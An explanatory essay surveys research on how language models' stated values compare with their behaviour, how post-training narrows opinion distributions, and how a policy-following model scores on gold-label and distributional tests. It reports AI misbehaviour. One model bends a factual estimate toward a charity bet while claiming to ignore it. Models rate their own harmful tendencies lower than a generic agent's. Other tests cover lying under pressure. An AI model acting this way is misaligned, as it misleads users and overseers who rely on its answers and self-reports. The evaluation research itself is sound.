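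*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) moved further from the questionnaire by grading everything a model did during a task. It contains 394 simulated software environments and 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict. Four models showed strikingly different priorities when given the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks. This may be partly because the tasks left the conflict implicit, whereas questionnaires usually spell it out, which makes it easier for a model to give the respectable answer.

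The models also behaved much like each other. On one list of everyday values, privacy came last or second to last for all 14 models that Dong and colleagues tested as agents. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports even greater similarity among ten leading models, whose choices in 3,000 dilemmas correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair. The values these models endorsed in a questionnaire only weakly matched their choices. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) describes a similar result by Shen and colleagues (2025), who measured values in three ways and found that none predicted behaviour well.

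The size of the gap depends heavily on the answers a researcher allows. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 models in a paper that shares the title *Mind the Gap* with the study of Asian opinion. Each model ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between them in pairs. The researchers compared this ranking with one based on the model's choices in 3,000 written dilemmas:

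- When the models had to choose a side in both parts, the match between the rankings varied widely. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2.
- When the models could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract part only, that model's correlation rose to about 0.7. Its remaining choices presumably reflected stronger preferences.
- When they could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices remained.

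The same model can therefore look principled or hypocritical depending on the answer options it is given. The third result doesn't show that the models abandoned their values, since answering "depends" to nearly every dilemma doesn't go against any of them.

Another approach is to ask a model how it would behave and check whether it is right. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this with nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They tested small models as well as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the models saw only a description of the situations, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour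 just as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still (0.35). The frontier models were no better at recognising their own tendencies.

When asked about themselves, the models estimated rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than when asked about a generic agent. This is a strong reason not to accept a model's description of its own character as evidence that training worked. It doesn't show that models lack values, because a person can care about honesty and still be bad at predicting when they will lie.

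There is also good evidence that models' preferences affect their conduct. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate leisure activities, then asked them in separate conversations to pick one of two activities at random for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had rated highly. In an exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

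Some of these influences were ones no developer would want. In one test, a user asked how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 said it would ignore the bet, but it started with an estimate of 54 million and kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million. Anthropic presumably hoped the model would care about good causes, but here that concern distorted a factual answer while the model claimed to be honest. The model would have received full marks on a questionnaire about charity, which would not have detected this problem.

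Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases were small, and that they developed most of the tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than its competitors. Their results needn't conflict with the others. A preference between two hobbies is close to the choice it predicts, while endorsing "honesty" doesn't show what a model will do when honesty has a downside. If that explanation is right, moral tests will predict a model's conduct better when their questions are more like what the model does in use.

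### How training narrows the answers

Developers change the spread of a model's answers when they train it to be an assistant. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's answers to GlobalOpinionQA and Americans' answers. A smaller distance means a closer match.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
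|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The results for Japan and Germany followed the same pattern. The models' answers also became less varied, which suggests that the distance grew at least partly because the answers concentrated on fewer options. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-3's answers moved closer to people's instead, but Sorensen and colleagues couldn't confirm how OpenAI had trained the versions they compared.

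Later tests support the finding but limit its scope. In Hu and colleagues' tests, post-training worsened the match only on questions where people were fairly divided. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests, it made their largest open model better at stating percentages. In Kambhatla and colleagues' comparison, a version of Claude 3.5 scored 85.4 out of 100 when it stated the human percentages and 61.0 when it was scored on its own repeated answers, though sampling error probably explains some of that gap. Training seems to have narrowed the range of answers these models give without removing their ability to report public opinion.

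A developer can reverse the narrowing by training on survey results. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, on the Pew questions in OpinionQA. The training rewarded the model for giving each answer letter a probability equal to the share of respondents who chose that answer. This cut the average distance on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13.

Much of that improvement may have come from making the model less certain. Jo also tried changing only the original model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17, achieving more than half of the gain from training. The rest of the gain presumably came from the model learning something about which answers are popular. Training on one topic also nearly always helped with others. For example, training on politics brought the model's answers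 about trust in institutions closer to people's.

The side effects were hard to predict. After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on a general knowledge test. The version trained on *Family Feud* answers improved on that test but got worse at creative writing. It left about one in three stories unfinished, and in one joke it asked why the scarecrow won an award but didn't give the punchline.

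Training a model to match human answers probably doesn't always cause this loss. *Family Feud* answers are only a few words long, so the model may have learned to stop early, which Jo suggests is why its replies were shorter. The version trained on OpinionQA, which learned only to choose letters, showed no such loss. The loss might also be smaller in a larger model.

The OpinionQA version raises a more serious doubt about what the score measures. Training made its multiple-choice answers much more like the public's. But Jo asked it several open questions, including what it thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and found no discernible difference from the original model's replies.

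### When narrow answers are intended

A developer may want an assistant to answer consistently so that it does not give two people opposite advice on the same problem. Bad answers are also easier to notice and correct when they appear in every test than when they appear in 5% of conversations.

A distributional test counts this consistency as an error, especially on questions that divide people. If post-training increased the distance from human answers, the change is real, but a researcher can't tell from the score whether the training failed or did what the developer wanted.

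Knowing what people think, answering as they would and holding a view are three different things. A model holds a view, at least in the sense that matters to a developer, if it gives the same answer in its own voice across different wordings and acts accordingly. Developers have good reason to want almost any assistant to know what people think, while answering as people would is mainly useful for simulating surveys. Whether a model should hold or express a view on abortion is a policy decision that comparison with a poll can't settle. Röttger and colleagues' results also suggest that a model may hold views on only some questions. The models they tested gave the same answer to some statements however the researchers asked, but their answers to others looked more like draws from a range of opinions.

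Gold labels can penalise intended behaviour too. The Political Compass Test treats a neutral reply as invalid, even if the developer trained the model to be neutral. Nguyen and Ahmad found that Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate abortion or homosexuality under any of 30 prompts, so it had no position on their cultural map. They point out that safety training is most likely to make a model avoid the questions that best separate cultures. As developers get better at training models to withhold opinions, these tests will have fewer answers to score.

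### A model that follows its policy and fails both tests

Suppose a developer's written policy tells its model to explain the main positions on abortion without taking a side, much as Anthropic's published list of traits did in 2025. A researcher asks the model 100 times whether abortion is morally acceptable. Each time, the model follows the policy by setting out both cases fairly and giving no verdict.

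The researcher scores the model against the 2025 Gallup poll. The gold label is "acceptable", the most common answer, and the human distribution is 49% "acceptable", 40% "wrong" and 11% neither. The table compares this model with two others that ignore the policy. The distance is the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match the poll's distribution.

| Model | Matches the gold label | Distance from the poll | Follows the policy |
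|---|---|---|---|
| Explains both sides and gives no verdict | 0% | 0.89 | Always |
| Always says "acceptable" | 100% | 0.51 | Never |
| Answers in the same proportions as the public | 49% | 0 | 11% of the time |

The model that follows its developer's policy scores lowest on both tests. The model with a perfect gold-label score breaks the policy in every reply, and the one with a perfect distributional score breaks it in 89% of replies. Training on either score would therefore reward the model for breaking the policy.

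Changing how the researcher treats neutral replies doesn't help much. If the researcher drops them, the model has no score. If the prompt demands "acceptable" or "wrong", the model may pick one, but the score then measures how it answers under pressure that few users apply.

A test of the policy would begin with the questions that users ask and check whether the model does what the document says. For abortion, it might measure:

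- how often the model keeps its opinion to itself, both at first and after the user insists on an answer;
- whether supporters and opponents would each recognise their own case in its explanation;
- whether it reports medical facts and poll results accurately, even when they are awkward for one side;
- whether it gives equally good help to a user writing to a politician for abortion rights and one writing against them;
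- whether it still gives clear answers to questions that the policy doesn't cover, such as whether it is wrong to kick a dog.

Without the last check, a model that avoided every moral question would score very well. Evaluators should also report each check's result separately. If a model kept to the policy in 97 of 100 first replies but only 60 of 100 after the user insisted, the developer would know to work on how the model responds to insistence. An average of 78.5% would hide that problem.

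This answer key, like any based on written rules, can't show that the policy is good. People who think abortion is gravely wrong, or that banning it is, may reasonably object to a model that passes.

The test also depends on the policy being clear. Mahajan and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who put models in situations where the principles in their developers' documents conflict. The documents contained contradictions and gaps, which strong disagreement between models predicted well. When models trained on the same document behave differently, the developer may need to rewrite the document before judging which model was wrong.
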